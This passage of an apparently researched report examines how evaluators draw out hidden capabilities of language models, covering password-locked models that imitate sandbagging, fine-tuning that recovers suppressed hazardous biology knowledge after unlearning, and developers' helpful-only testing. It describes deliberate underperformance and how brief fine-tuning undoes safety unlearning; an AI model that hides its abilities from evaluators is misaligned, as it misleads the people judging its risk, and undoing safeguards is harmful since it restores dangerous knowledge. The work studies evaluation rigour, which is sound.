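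Training on weak examples worked less well. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, an older and less capable model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but stayed below the scores they reached with the password. Adding more of these answers did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this finding to Anthropic's 2024 assessment of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude. If an assessor's examples are worse than the model's best work, a low score after training does not show that the model has reached its limit. This will become a larger problem as models become more capable than the experts who write the examples.

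If nobody can write good answers but someone can recognise them, reinforcement learning is an alternative. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability, provided the locked model sometimes answered correctly. It worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because there were too few correct answers to reward, and it never improved a model that wrote random text.

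These password-locked models are only a stand-in for real cases. A password is a simple switch, and the researchers had trained the hidden ability to a high level shortly before locking it, which may have made it easy to recover. In a small experiment with 18-million-parameter models, ability locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to recover as ability locked later. Greenblatt and colleagues did not study models that developers had deliberately made resistant to fine-tuning.

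### Estimating the effect of prompts nobody has found

Fine-tuning may also be useful for assessing closed models, whose users can change only the prompt. An assessor can test known prompting methods but not those that people will invent later. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, asked whether fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, could provide a safety margin for these future methods.

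"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, and saved eight versions of the model during each. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. The study then tried 11 ways to raise each model's WMDP-Bio score. Five added text to the prompt, and six changed the model's activations or weights. The same added text had to work for every question, so it could not simply push the model towards one particular answer.

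The table shows the best-performing version from each unlearning method, with scores in percent. The original model scored 70%. The last two columns give recovery fractions calculated from these scores.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt-based result | Best result from changing the model | Recovery fraction, prompts | Recovery fraction, changed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
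| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that most of these models knew almost nothing about the subject. Fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR resisted fine-tuning, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model had difficulty writing fluently.

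To estimate how reliably fine-tuning matches or exceeds prompting in general, Che and colleagues used two kinds of fine-tuning, one that adjusts all the weights and one that trains small added components. They compared the better of these two results with the best of the five prompt-based results. Fine-tuning did at least as well in 64 of the 65 models.

The UK AI Security Institute then ran a stricter test, using its own prompt-based methods, which the people who had trained the models could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these methods in 60 of the 65 models. Its results are therefore usually an upper bound on what an unforeseen prompt could achieve, but the five exceptions show that this is not guaranteed.

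The count of 65 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the models descend from one 8-billion-parameter model and most belong to groups of eight that differ only in how long the unlearning ran. For the original model, which had no suppressed knowledge, the best prompt-based method instead beat the best change to the model, raising the score to 75% compared with 71%. The safety margin may therefore apply mainly to knowledge that someone has tried to hide.

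Fine-tuning can give a cautious upper bound on capability without predicting which models are most vulnerable to prompts. The effects of milder changes, such as fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text or deleting selected weights, tracked the success of the prompts more closely. In a statistical model with four predictors, using results from both changed models and prompts, rather than prompts alone, raised the correlation with the worst prompt-based result from 0.77 to 0.83. An assessor with access to the weights can therefore learn something about a closed model that testing prompts alone would miss.

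### Who tests what in 2026

Developers now commonly test a version of the model without refusals, called helpful-only. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for expert testing and for the automated biology tests on which refusals had lowered the scores. It used the final version for automated tests of more advanced biological design. Anthropic reports using extended thinking, web search and research tools in these tests, but does not mention fine-tuning for the tasks.

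Despite the attempt to remove refusals, the helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of the biology tasks, although Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions. Experts also found the model overconfident and unoriginal, and Anthropic notes that these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. The helpful-only version may therefore understate the model's full ability in some respects, although it was intended to show it.

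The results also depend on who evaluates the model and on small changes to the test software. Two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on the same scale. When Anthropic updated a virology test to support newer thinking settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

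How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and safeguards the models accordingly, so underestimating this ability would change little. But Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, and that conclusion would be wrong if the tests had missed enough of the model's ability.

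Outside assessors can get similar access. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI provided a version of the model without learned refusals or external filters. Anthropic has also used a helpful-only model outside biology, in a July 2026 test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign. It found that version far from capable of doing so alone, while the fully trained model refused.

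Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos only for approved organisations. Fable's safeguards could therefore cause a low default score on a biology test, even if Mythos answered the same questions correctly.

There is less public evidence that developers fine-tune their models for dangerous tasks before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS. But further training can improve performance. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5 for biology and drug research, outperformed GPT-5.5 on beneficial biology tasks. OpenAI rated its biological and chemical capability High, the level below Critical. The improvement does not show whether the extra training drew out knowledge GPT-5.5 already had or added new knowledge, but an assessment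 that only removed refusals from GPT-5.5 would not have measured it.

Readers of these reports often cannot tell how hard the assessors tried to draw out a model's capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports and found that all of them fell short on providing example test questions and describing elicitation conditions in detail. Developers have reasons to withhold some of this, because training details could help an attacker and published questions can end up in training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is public only in redacted form. But without knowing the number of attempts, the tools and the training used, an outsider cannot judge whether a low score is a reasonable upper estimate of what anyone could get the model to do.

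### Training too weakly and teaching the test

Weak elicitation has already produced misleading results. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, had measured it at 0.51. These tasks require many steps and tool use, so gaps this large are less likely on factual questions unless the model refuses to answer or someone has suppressed its knowledge.

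Wallace and colleagues list reasons why they too may have underestimated GPT-OSS. Their specialist training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not combine the model with other models. Any of these limits could have caused them to miss abilities that a better-equipped attacker would find.

Too much training on the wrong material can instead make a model seem more dangerous than it is. If the training questions resemble the test, the score may rise because the model has learned the answers or the format, without becoming more useful to an attacker. This is a particular concern for GPT-OSS because OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data, so specialist training may have taught the model facts it had not learned in pretraining.

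Knowledge that fine-tuning adds to an open model still counts towards the risk if an attacker could teach it as cheaply as the evaluators did. It is less relevant for a closed model that users cannot train. Fine-tuning can also overestimate and underestimate a model's capabilities at the same time, when it teaches the format of a test but fails to bring out other knowledge.

Assessors can use comparison models to measure how much new capability the fine-tuning teaches and how much hidden capability it recovers. They can measure the first by giving the same training to a model that never saw the hazardous material, and the second by giving it to a password-locked model. If a method restores only 10 of the 40 points that the assessor knows are hidden, its failure to raise another model's score is weak evidence that the other model has no hidden capability.

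Whether it is better to risk overestimating or underestimating a model's capabilities depends on which error the developer can undo. Overestimating a closed model may lead to unnecessary restrictions, which the developer can later relax. Underestimating an open model is harder to correct, because people will still have the weights when someone finds a better way to use them.
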